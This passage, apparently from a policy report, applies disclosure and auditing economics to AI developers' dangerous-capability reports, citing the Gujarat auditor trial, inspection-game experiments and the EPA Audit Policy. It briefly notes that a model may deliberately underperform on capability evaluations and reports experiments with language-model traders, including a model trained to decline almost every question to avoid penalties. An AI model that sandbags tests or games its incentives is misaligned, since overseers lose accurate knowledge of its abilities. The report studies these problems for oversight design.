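Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, say that firms that stay silent about known risks can "ride on the coattails" of firms that don't know their own. The untested firms want to prove they have nothing to hide, because the others' silence makes them look worse than they are. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not certify this, because it might miss a hidden test. A government has a better chance because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. In the insurance example, if a regulator could reliably identify which developers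 had run a test, those that had tested and stayed silent could no longer pass as untested, and the unravelling would restart.

### Mandatory and voluntary disclosure

A law requiring developers to publish any test results they have would also stop those with bad results from passing as untested, but it would reduce the value of testing to developers. If everyone obeys the law, a silent developer must be untested, so insurers charge it the average premium of 50. A developer that tests will pay more than 50 if the results are bad and less if they are good, but on average it will still pay 50, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

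Under voluntary disclosure, a developer that tests pays 41.4 on average, because it publishes good results and hides bad ones. An untested developer pays 58.6. Testing therefore saves a developer 17.2 on average, and if half of all developers can test for less than that, half will. Insurers then see results for about 29% of models, compared with none when disclosure is mandatory.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a test still has some value to a firm under mandatory disclosure, because knowing its product's risk helps it set a better price, but that value is always lower than under voluntary disclosure. They find that either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes full use of the information firms have, while voluntary disclosure leads more firms to look for information, and some of them find good news that helps consumers choose.

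This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker for dangerous capabilities. The extra information the public gets is about products that are safer than people feared, but a regulator mostly wants to know about the others. In the insurance example, about 21% of developers know that their models are more dangerous than 58.6, and none of them disclose it. At best, some of them may add safeguards voluntarily because they know about the danger.

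An earlier paper, *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), reached different conclusions by assuming that testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, every developer might as well run a free test, because it can hide a bad result. Insurers know this, so they assume the worst about a developer that stays silent, as in Grossman's argument, and all results become known. If disclosure is mandatory, a developer that dislikes risk may refuse even a free test, so a duty to disclose can leave the public with less information than no duty would.

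Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. In the insurance example, much of the 17.2 comes from the developer paying less than the true risk warrants, which benefits the developer but not society. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies Shavell's result by showing that if sellers already know more than buyers before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer leads to the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can sometimes do better. This applies to AI developers, who know how they trained a model and how its predecessors performed.

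Liability can make the choice of disclosure rule less important. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers don't need to know the risk if they will be compensated for harm, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care, and the conflict between testing and disclosure remains. Strict liability works less well for catastrophic risks, where the harm could far exceed what a developer can pay.

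### When customers and regulators both read the report

Insurers and regulators both count a model's danger against its developer, but some readers of a capability report are looking for a powerful product. A model that can find unknown software flaws is worth more to a security company and may attract investors. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a similar problem, in which a firm wants investors to know it has good prospects, but a competitor also sees how the firm raises money and may react to what it learns.

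In the running example, suppose showing a high capability wins business worth 60. If customers and the regulator read the same report, an honest developer gains 60 but bears a burden of 100, for a net cost of 40. A developer that understates the capability gives up the 60 unless an audit reveals the truth, so concealment costs it p × d × (400 − 60) on average. It will therefore report honestly if the chance of discovery, p × d, is at least 40/340, or about 0.12, which is about half the chance required without the sales motive.

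This works only if the developer has to tell both audiences the same thing. If it can demonstrate the capability to customers in private, it earns the 60 either way, and the required chance of discovery goes back up to 0.25. A regulator could therefore check a developer's capability report against its sales material. A company that promotes a model as an expert at finding security flaws, but reports that it found no significant cyber capability, would need to explain the discrepancy.

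If the gain from sales exceeds the burden, the developer has no reason to hide the capability and may exaggerate it. Strategic ignorance is therefore most likely for capabilities that few customers want. Skill at making biological weapons probably has less commercial value than skill at hacking, although a model's general knowledge of biology sells well.

Gertner and colleagues find that the reasonable outcomes in their model are those that give the firm the highest gross profit on average, before anyone knows whether its prospects are good or bad. If the same logic applies with a regulator in place of the competitor, developers will prefer vague reports whenever vagueness lowers their average burden. Suppose the regulator imposes a burden of 20 on every model when reports are vague, and a burden of 100 on only the dangerous 30% when reports identify them. The average burden is then 30 with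 clear reports and 20 with vague ones, so reports will be vague. If the regulator instead imposed a burden of 40 on every model when reports are vague, clear reports would give developers the lower average burden.

### Making ignorance expensive

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Institute for Law and AI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn about reporting duties that apply only when a company carries out a risk assessment. If the law sets no minimum requirements for the assessment, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. The table compares possible responses, using the figures from the start of the section.

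| Rule | Cost of testing and reporting | Cost of not testing | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for ignorance | 33 | 7.5 | no |
| Half the burden for developers that test and report | 18 | 7.5 | no |
| The same sanction for ignorance as for lying (300) | 33 | 30 | no |
| A fine of 30 for every release without a test | 33 | 37.5 | yes |
| Every untested model bears the full burden | 33 | 100 | yes |

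Leniency alone does little to get a developer to run the test. The burden on a developer that tests and reports would have to fall from 100 to 15 before testing was in its interest, and at that level few of the safeguards would be left.

A small fine for skipping the test works better than a huge sanction for failing to find a dangerous capability. The regulator can ask for a test record with every release, so it notices every missing test without relying on an auditor to find a capability the developer never looked for. The sanction of 340 applies only to the 7.5% of untested models that are dangerous and that an audit exposes.

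Under the last rule in the table, the law treats silence as the worst case, as the market was supposed to do through unravelling. This makes developers test without audits, although the regulator still needs audits to stop them lying about the results. However, the rule would heavily burden small developers with harmless models if the test cost much more than 3. The regulator could exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous, but it would need a cheap way to recognise them.

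Both rules give a developer a reason to submit the weakest test that counts. If developers are fined for having no test, a developer could still choose the half-strength test and pay 20.25 instead of 33. A compulsory test therefore needs a minimum standard of elicitation.

#### What a minimum standard can specify

Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly control how firms test, it should simply make disclosure mandatory, but real rules fall well short of that control. They point out that American regulations required manufacturers to test bicycle brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and to test whether a mattress resisted a flame for 30 minutes but not whether its smoke was toxic. A rule for AI might specify the number of tokens per task but not the scaffolding, which made the difference between 5% and 71% in Barnett and Thiergart's example.

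Barnett and Thiergart suggest a more flexible benchmark. To rule out misuse, testers have to be better than potential attackers at bringing out a model's dangerous abilities. A standard based on this would require giving testers a budget at least as large as a plausible attacker's and a version of the model without its safety training. The standard would rise automatically as attackers' tools improved. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a well-resourced government. They also think the benchmark doesn't cover a model that acts dangerously on its own.

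DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that when sellers choose their own tests, simple pass/fail certificates are likely to dominate the market. A statement that an AI model is "below the threshold" is such a certificate, and it doesn't show whether the AI model only just passed. In the paper's model, a planner can improve outcomes by raising the standard for certification. A regulator could also require the underlying scores and a record of the effort behind them, so that a later auditor could judge how far below the threshold the AI model was.

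### Protecting what a self-audit finds

Environmental regulators have faced a similar problem. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a costly review that the Coors Brewing Company carried out of its operations in Golden, Colorado. The company discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions, which the state would never have known about without the review. Coors disclosed the emissions, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines.

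In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must investigate a problem before it can fix it, but investigating makes the problem easier for the regulator to detect, for example by creating documents. Suppose a problem does harm of 100, and the regulator detects it 30% of the time if the firm has investigated and 15% of the time if it hasn't. An informed firm has the right incentive to fix the problem if it expects to pay 100 for leaving it unfixed, which requires a fine of about 333. At that fine, a firm that never investigated expects to pay only 50.

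This discourages investigation in two ways. If the problem would cost 80 to fix, society would gain 20 from the repair, but the firm would spend 80 to avoid an expected fine of 50. If it would cost 120, it isn't worth fixing, and finding it only raises the firm's expected fine from 50 to 100. Most public complaints concerned the second kind of case. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that the first would be a problem even if firms never paid for harms that weren't worth fixing.

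Their ideal solution is a heavier fine for firms that didn't investigate, about 667 in this example, so that every firm expects to pay 100. Since a regulator often can't see whether a firm investigated, they propose three substitutes.

One option is to set the fine according to how the regulator found the problem. In the article's numerical example, 70% of the investigating firms that get caught are caught with revealing documents, compared with 20% of the others. If the fine is 133 when such documents turn up and 800 when they don't, both kinds of firm expect to pay 100. (The article gives the lower fine as a third of the harm, but the calculation works only with four thirds.) This would be awkward for capability reports, where the revealing document might be a test result that the developer had hidden. The developer would then get the lower fine despite having deliberately concealed the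 result.

Disclosure is a better substitute. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms pay less for problems they report, but here the higher charge for anything the regulator finds applies whether or not the firm knew about it. The single sanction of 340 for both lying and ignorance follows the same principle. Pfaff and Sanchirico caution that firms might disclose minor problems to draw attention away from serious ones, and that the regulator must stay ready to inspect even if everyone reports. Some firms will also have good reason not to investigate and will therefore have nothing to disclose, so the regulator still has to carry out some audits.

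The remaining substitute, called inverse negligence, is an extra fine when the regulator finds a problem that the firm would have fixed if it had known about it. This fine punishes the firm for not knowing, whereas criminal law usually punishes a firm more if it knew about a harm and left it alone. For AI, the extra fine could apply to a missed capability for which any informed developer would have added safeguards. The regulator would need to know roughly what those safeguards cost.

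Businesses have generally asked for protection instead. By 2000, 21 American states had passed laws that kept the findings of environmental self-audits out of legal proceedings, and some also offered immunity for problems that firms found and corrected. In the running example, suppose an honest report exposes a developer to lawsuits that cost it 40. Testing and reporting then costs 45 on average. Full protection lowers this to 33, but not testing still costs only 7.5. Protection also has to be limited, since Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections tended to reduce toxic pollution while sweeping immunity increased it.

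Arnold and Llerena suggest letting AI companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for looking for problems. They also favour regular reports over reports tied to each release, which give companies a reason to rush their assessments before a launch. A government could learn from an anonymous report that models with a certain capability now exist, with little burden on the developer beyond running the test. But the regulator could not require safeguards for a model it could not identify, so anonymity suits early warnings and near misses better than a finding that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

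## Laboratory games and randomised trials of auditing

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and sees every violation, including those that no inspector finds. Researchers can therefore check whether people respond to audits and penalties as the models predict. Field trials are harder because researchers need their own measure of the truth to compare with what people report.

### Thieves and inspectors

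The inspection game predicts that a heavier penalty will reduce inspections and leave violations unchanged. Rauhut tested this with 196 participants in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009). *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design in detail.

Students at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors and half became potential thieves for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer randomly formed groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to find out what one of the potential thieves had done, and received 10 points for uncovering a theft.

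A thief who was caught paid a fine of 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15. About half the participants started with the low fine and the rest with the high one, which separated the effect of the fine from the effect of practice.

An inspector is indifferent about inspecting when the theft rate is 50% (5/10), whatever the fine. A potential thief is indifferent about stealing when the inspection rate is 83% (5/6) with the low fine, or 20% (5/25) with the high one. If everyone played the mixed equilibrium, the higher fine would therefore cut the inspection rate by 63 percentage points and not change the theft rate.

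Theft and inspections both fell under the higher fine, by 21 and 15 percentage points respectively in early results (Rauhut 2006, in *Crime and Punishment*). Inspectors cut inspections by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. They inspected too little when the fine was low, so thieves stole more, and too much when it was high, so thieves stole less.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are limited in their strategic reasoning. Perfectly rational inspectors would have inspected less until theft was profitable again. The 2009 analysis also found that participants learned slowly. The stakes may have contributed, since an inspection cost an inspector only about 10 euro cents, while the high fine cost a thief €2.50.

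A regulator that adjusts as slowly as these inspectors would get some of the benefits of commitment without committing. In the running example, tripling the concealment sanction to 900 lowers the equilibrium audit rate from 25% to 10%. An auditor that made only a quarter of that cut would still check about 21% of reports, so a concealer would expect to lose about 210, compared with a burden of 100 for reporting honestly. This benefit may not last, because the participants had 15 rounds at each fine, whereas an agency that finds nothing year after year has plenty of time to cut its audits.

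In the 2015 experiment, with 200 participants, Rauhut tested the other half of the theory by varying the inspectors' incentives. In equilibrium, stronger incentives to inspect should reduce theft without increasing inspections, because thieves anticipate the inspectors' response. Theft fell, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, participants responded to their own payoffs more than the theory predicts. The results support Tsebelis's advice to change the payoffs of the police, but count against the claim that penalties have no effect on crime.

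#### Bonuses for compliance

Instead of fining violators, an authority could reward people it inspects and finds complying. In theory, this can backfire if the inspector has to pay the reward, because a higher cost of inspecting honest people leads to more violations, as it did in the running example.

*Encouraging compliance* (2012) compared bonuses and fines in a laboratory inspection game. Fines reduced violations, as theory predicted, but bonuses affected compliance much less than predicted. When the auditor can't commit to an audit rate, a refund for developers that pass an audit, like the rebates in Border and Sobel's model, might therefore do less harm than the inspection game implies. The experiment still suggests that fines are more dependable.

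### Who pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat

Unlike the inspectors in Leipzig, private auditors often have a reason to please the companies they audit, because those companies choose and pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to run a two-year trial of a different arrangement, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

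Since 1996, Gujarat had required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports.

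Plants and auditors said that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants under the ordinary system paid 24,000 on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the trial, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and hardly reviewed them.

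The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
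- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced and typically took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

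Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. Those plants' auditors did not know this might happen, and the regulator never saw the results. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare auditors' reports with an independent measurement under both systems.

#### What happened to false readings

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit lets the plant avoid penalties and probably attracts less attention than a very low one.

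The table covers all the air and water pollutants that Duflo and colleagues compared. The last row is an estimate derived from their results and assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
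| Difference (false reports of compliance) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of violations that auditors reported | about 35% | about 86% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported airborne particle levels just under the limit at 39% of plants, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second), and the same firms reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors didn't account for the improvement. The evidence from these firms is less precise on the size of the gap between audits and back-checks, and the estimated improvement there could be due to chance.

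The last row of the table corresponds to detection accuracy, d, in the models. In the running example, honest reporting requires a 25% chance of discovery. To achieve this, a regulator would have to audit about 71% of capability reports with auditors like those under the ordinary system, but only about 29% with auditors like those under the reformed system. The pollution figures don't carry over to AI, but they illustrate how much an auditor's incentives can matter when the measuring equipment stays the same.

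#### Which part of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the reform as a single package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. With higher pay but no back-checks, an auditor could take the money and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, plants could still choose their auditors, so auditors would want a reputation for leniency even with back-checks.

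The accuracy bonus came a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) when the bonus began, with no similar change at the other plants. The timing fits the bonus well, but this comparison isn't randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time.

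The bonus also avoids the problem with bounties in Bova and colleagues' model, where good auditors lose their income once companies behave well. In Gujarat an accurate auditor could earn the bonus at a clean plant as easily as at a dirty one. This works partly because pollution readings are numbers, so an auditor that invents a reading for a clean plant will probably get it wrong, and a back-check can reveal the error. An auditor that only has to say whether an AI model is above or below a threshold could do no work, answer "below" every time and be right about every safe model. A similar bonus for AI auditors would therefore need to reward accurate scores instead of correct verdicts.

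#### What happened to pollution

In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed audit system than at plants under the ordinary one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the smaller estimated fall in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they think those readings were genuine.

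The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters. The regulator's records suggest that a plant slightly over the limit had little reason to change because it had little to fear from an honest report. When inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the regulator's responses were closure notices or orders to cut off the plant's power, compared with more than 70% when pollution was above 10 times the limit.

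For capability reports, the equivalent would be a regulator that receives accurate reports but acts only on the most alarming ones. Developers whose models are slightly above the threshold could then report honestly and still not add the required safeguards.

The reform also did not reduce the number of missing reports. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year, though the regulator could close them for this. Some said that the rules did not apply to them. The results suggest that particularly dirty plants under the ordinary system were avoiding audits, which is another form of the strategic silence that worries regulators of AI.

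Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but caution that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They measured the effects over only two years, and the colleges that did the back-checks might have started to collude with auditors if the system had continued.

### Language models as traders and auditors

Researchers have begun to run similar experiments with AI models in place of people. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, which contains a condition for honesty like the one adapted from Kaplow and Shavell, tests its mechanism on two agents powered by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. One agent plays a trader who proposes a financial position and knows whether it breaks the risk limits. The other plays a risk manager who approves or rejects the position. The trader submits only the proposal in one version of the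 experiment, and in the other adds a short explanation and specific claims that an audit can check, such as whether the risk is within the limit.

The experiment ran 200 episodes of each setting with each of five random seeds. About half of the proposals were close to the limits but complied with them. The risk manager approved at most 9% of these without the specific claims and more than 96% with them. The claims helped even without audits, and approvals of proposals that broke the limits stayed below 1% in this part of the experiment.

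That last result makes the experiment a weak test of deterrence. If the trader lied whenever lying was to its advantage, removing the audits should have led to many more bad approvals. A second part varied the trader's gain from an approval and its loss from a failed audit, with a 30% chance of an audit. The table compares the results with the paper's condition for honesty, ignoring any difference in cost between preparing true and false reports.

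| Gain from approval | Loss if an audit fails | Detection needed for honesty | Predicted behaviour at 30% | Bad approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | lies | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | lies | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | honest | 0.0% |

A calculating trader would have lied in the first two settings, and most of the lies would have escaped an audit. The trader in the experiment almost never got a bad proposal approved in any setting. The paper attributes this to the threat of audits, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4.1 mostly filled in the form truthfully whatever the incentives. According to the discussion section, the trader deceives more when the temptation is high and there are no audits, but the paper's tables contain no results for that combination.

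The experiment is more informative about the format of a report. A cautious reader who can't tell a safe borderline case from a dangerous one may reject both. Specific, checkable claims can prevent this. In a capability report, these might include the number of tokens per task, the tools the model had and the score on each test. The audits in the experiment were far better than any audit of a frontier model, since the program that ran the experiment had the right answer for every claim.

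In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the incentives did change behaviour, because they were part of the models' training. The model that answered the programming questions could also decline to answer. When the researchers trained it without an auditor, it learned to decline almost everything, but training it alongside an auditor avoided this. A model that stops answering to avoid penalties for wrong answers resembles a developer that stops testing to avoid bad results, but only in its incentives. Training directly reinforces rewarded behaviour over a great many rounds, and a regulator has no comparable way to shape a company.

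#### A simulated market for evaluations

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole market rather than a single audit. The model has six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, news media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 simulated months, developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work, and the evaluator publishes their scores on up to 13 benchmarks. Language models make these organisations' strategic decisions in some runs, and fixed rules determine them in others.

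Dave and colleagues used the simulation to study whether evaluators should keep their test questions, and the weight they give to different skills, secret. Secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. Developers in the simulation can't see the true weights, but they gradually improve their guesses by comparing the scores they expected with those they got. An auditor that relies on a secret test for dangerous capabilities could face the same problem if it gives the same developers detailed results at every release.

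However, the simulated developers want high scores, while a real developer near a capability threshold may want a low one. Dave and colleagues call their simulation a hypothesis generator and acknowledge that its structure partly determines its results. For example, they assume that benchmarks reward a different mix of skills from the one customers need. The simulation can suggest side effects that a regulator might overlook, but it can't show how often real developers would understate their models' capabilities.

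### From factories to frontier developers

The Gujarat trial is the closest of these studies to capability reporting, because real businesses faced real penalties and had a reason to hide the truth. In the year before the trial, the authorities cut off power or water to about one plant in ten. But several conditions that made the reform work are missing in frontier AI.

Repeating a measurement was cheap, since a whole year's audit under the reform cost about $900 per plant. The auditors and the colleges also used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings usually meant that the auditor had got it wrong. Back-checking an AI audit in this way would expose an invented or altered score. It would do little about weak elicitation unless the back-checker had a larger token budget, and a higher score would then no longer prove that the first auditor had been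 careless or dishonest. True ability is even harder to measure if the model deliberately underperforms, because evaluators can't yet reliably detect this, as OpenAI concluded from its own tests of Astra.

Auditors in Gujarat also had many clients, and an audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants had a 96% chance of at least one. An AI auditor that examined two models a year would have only a 36% chance at the same rate. To reach 96%, the regulator would have to back-check about 80% of its audits. Random back-checks therefore save much less money when each auditor does only a few audits.

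The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital investment. The difference in pay between the most and least accurate auditors was 17,500 rupees, or about $350, per audit. A frontier developer could easily outbid that bonus, since a concealer in the running example saves $400 million if its auditor keeps quiet. Random assignment and a central fund would still remove the commercial pressure to please a client, but they would not stop a developer from offering the auditor a bribe or a well-paid job later.

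Random assignment may also be harder to arrange for frontier AI than it was in the trial, where more than 30 audit firms took part each year and any of them could audit any eligible plant. Few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly, and a new auditor has to learn how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex audits where getting to know a client is expensive. They add that auditors in a concentrated market may take more care of their reputations, but think recent American experience shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

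Violators in the Leipzig and Gujarat studies were not offered a lower penalty for confessing, so the studies provide evidence about audits, fines and auditors' pay, but not about leniency.

A government could try a similar reform on AI developers, but it would struggle to measure the effect. There are too few companies to compare one group with another, so the government would have to randomise by model release. Suppose it assigned ten releases to each system, and the rates of false reports were the same as in Gujarat, 29% and 5%. It could expect about three false reports under the ordinary system and either none or one under the reformed system, a difference that could easily arise by chance. A developer could also learn from an audit of one release how to prepare for the next, which would make the comparison less reliable.

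## What self-reporting programmes in other industries achieved

For decades, regulators in other industries have offered lower penalties to firms that report their own violations. The regulators' records show what firms chose to disclose, but it is harder to tell whether leniency made firms more honest, because the records omit violations that firms successfully hid.

### The terms of the EPA's Audit Policy

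Researchers have studied one of these programmes, the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy, in some detail. The agency adopted it in 1995, after cases like that of Coors led businesses to demand protection for what their self-audits uncovered. The policy, set out in EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (1995), offers lower penalties to firms that voluntarily discover, disclose and correct their violations.

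An EPA fine has an economic-benefit component, which takes back what the firm gained by breaking the rule, and a gravity component, which punishes the violation. The policy waives only the gravity component. A firm that skipped a year of waste tests and then reported it would still owe what it had saved, so it could not profit by breaking the rule on purpose.

Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, lists nine conditions for a full waiver. The main ones require the firm to:

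- find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme
- find it voluntarily, and not through a check that the law already requires
- disclose it within 21 days, and before the regulator announces an inspection
- correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a recurrence

The policy excludes repeat violations and any that caused serious harm. The EPA waives 75% of the gravity component for a firm that meets every condition except systematic discovery. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of firms that disclose in good faith, and it doesn't routinely ask for their audit reports.

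Two of these conditions would be awkward to apply to capability reports. If the law required developers to test for dangerous capabilities, their findings would not count as voluntary. A deadline also needs a starting date. Corporate Compliance Insights' *What Enforcement Record Says About Timely Disclosure* looks at letters in which the US government credited companies with reporting misconduct promptly, and none of the letters defines when the reporting period began. If a 21-day period had begun when OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it would have ended before the company confirmed that level.

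### What firms chose to disclose

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under the EPA's Audit Policy, and the agency cited these figures as evidence of success. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the types of violations in 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, about 3,400 violations in all, with more than 20,000 violations from the agency's ordinary enforcement in the same years.

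| | Audit Policy | Ordinary cases within the agency | Ordinary cases in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to report, notify or keep records | 92% | 18% | 4% |
| Violations of the main ban on unauthorised discharges into water | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any waiver | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

Firms mostly disclosed paperwork violations. Many of these came from a few very large cases, but they were still the most common type when each case is counted only once. Fines were also generally lower for Audit Policy violations than for other violations of the same law, which suggests that firms were disclosing the less serious ones.

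In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed 600 violations at 314 sites. Of these, 511 were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The EPA waived the gravity component of the fine, which was $2.38 million. The economic-benefit component was only $52,264.

Pfaff and Sanchirico think this split between the two components may explain the pattern. Suppose the gravity component makes up a share x of the total fine F, and the EPA has a probability p of finding the violation by itself. A firm that reports pays F × (1 − x), and one that keeps quiet expects to pay p × F. Reporting is cheaper if

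x > 1 − p

The share of the fine that the policy waives matters, but the size of the fine cancels out. The policy probably waives most of the fine for paperwork violations, because they save a firm little money. In five of the seven other cases with figures, the firm's economic benefit was 2% of the fine or less.

The same condition applies to capability reports if the burden K replaces the economic benefit as the part of the cost that leniency does not remove.

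| Case | Cost if caught | Cost of reporting | Share waived | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE's violations | $2.43 million | $52,264 | 98% | 2% |
| Running example (K = 100, S = 300) | 400 | 100 | 75% | 25% |
| The same with K = 500 | 800 | 500 | 37.5% | 62.5% |

GTE had reason to confess even if it thought it had only a 1 in 40 chance of being caught. A developer that expected a report to lead to burdensome safeguards would have reason to confess only if it thought discovery was much more likely. A programme that waives penalties but not safeguards may therefore receive mostly reports about models that need few safeguards.

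Pfaff and Sanchirico could not test this explanation systematically, and they offer several others. Missing paperwork may be cheaper to find than a leak. Disclosing illegal emissions can also expose a firm to private lawsuits, which are less of a risk when it discloses a paperwork violation it has already corrected. Some firms may have disclosed small violations to distract the regulator from large ones. Others may have found serious problems and fixed them without telling anyone, which would have benefited the environment without appearing in the programme's statistics.

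### Inspections before and after a disclosure

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, firms confess only if they might otherwise be caught. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found signs of this in the EPA's Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations after a recent inspection or enforcement action, or when the EPA had singled them out for extra scrutiny. Stafford likewise found that hazardous-waste facilities with frequent inspections disclosed more.

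*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 that did not. But the authorities already knew that the companies in the comparison group had broken the law. Inspections may prompt some companies to confess and expose others before they do. Both groups would then have a history of inspections, so the comparison could miss a real effect.

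Regulators also seem to reward disclosure with fewer inspections, although the policy doesn't promise this. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, matched 688 facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had not. The matched facilities had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. Over the next five years, the disclosing facilities had 17% fewer inspections than expected from the comparison group. They also had 20% fewer abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

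Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean recent records, where each outcome fell by 23%. Toffel and Short found no clear change in either outcome at facilities with a recent violation. Regulators may have seen self-reporting as a sign of responsibility at facilities with clean records, but as further evidence of poor compliance at those with recent violations.

Stafford's results for hazardous waste conflict with this. Disclosure also reduced the chance of a future inspection there, but facilities with poor records benefited more. The two studies cover different laws and use different methods, which may explain the disagreement. Facilities with poor records also have more inspections to avoid. If Stafford is right, strategic disclosure most benefits the firms with the most to hide. An AI developer could similarly disclose a minor capability in the hope of avoiding an audit that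 would reveal a major one.

It is also uncertain whether disclosure improved compliance. In Toffel and Short's earlier version, *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (2007), the odds that an inspection would find no violations more than doubled after a facility disclosed a violation. About 85% of inspections found none to begin with, so doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 92%. But Toffel and Short note that inspectors may go easier on a firm that has earned their goodwill.

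Data on abnormal releases avoid that problem because they don't depend on inspectors, but the facilities report those releases themselves. Matching also can't account for unrecorded differences between facilities. For example, a new manager who takes the rules seriously might order an audit, disclose the findings and fix the leaking tanks. The facility would then improve after its disclosure even if the Audit Policy had no effect on its behaviour.

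Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) concludes that self-reporting can help regulators identify firms that police themselves well, and that the lighter enforcement was warranted. The evidence for this is stronger for firms with good records than for the rest, and it doesn't show that a regulator could stop inspecting. *Virtue or Else* (Stanford Social Innovation Review) describes further work by Short and Toffel, in which firms kept their promises to police themselves more because regulators were watching than because they threatened them.

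### Cartels and the race to confess

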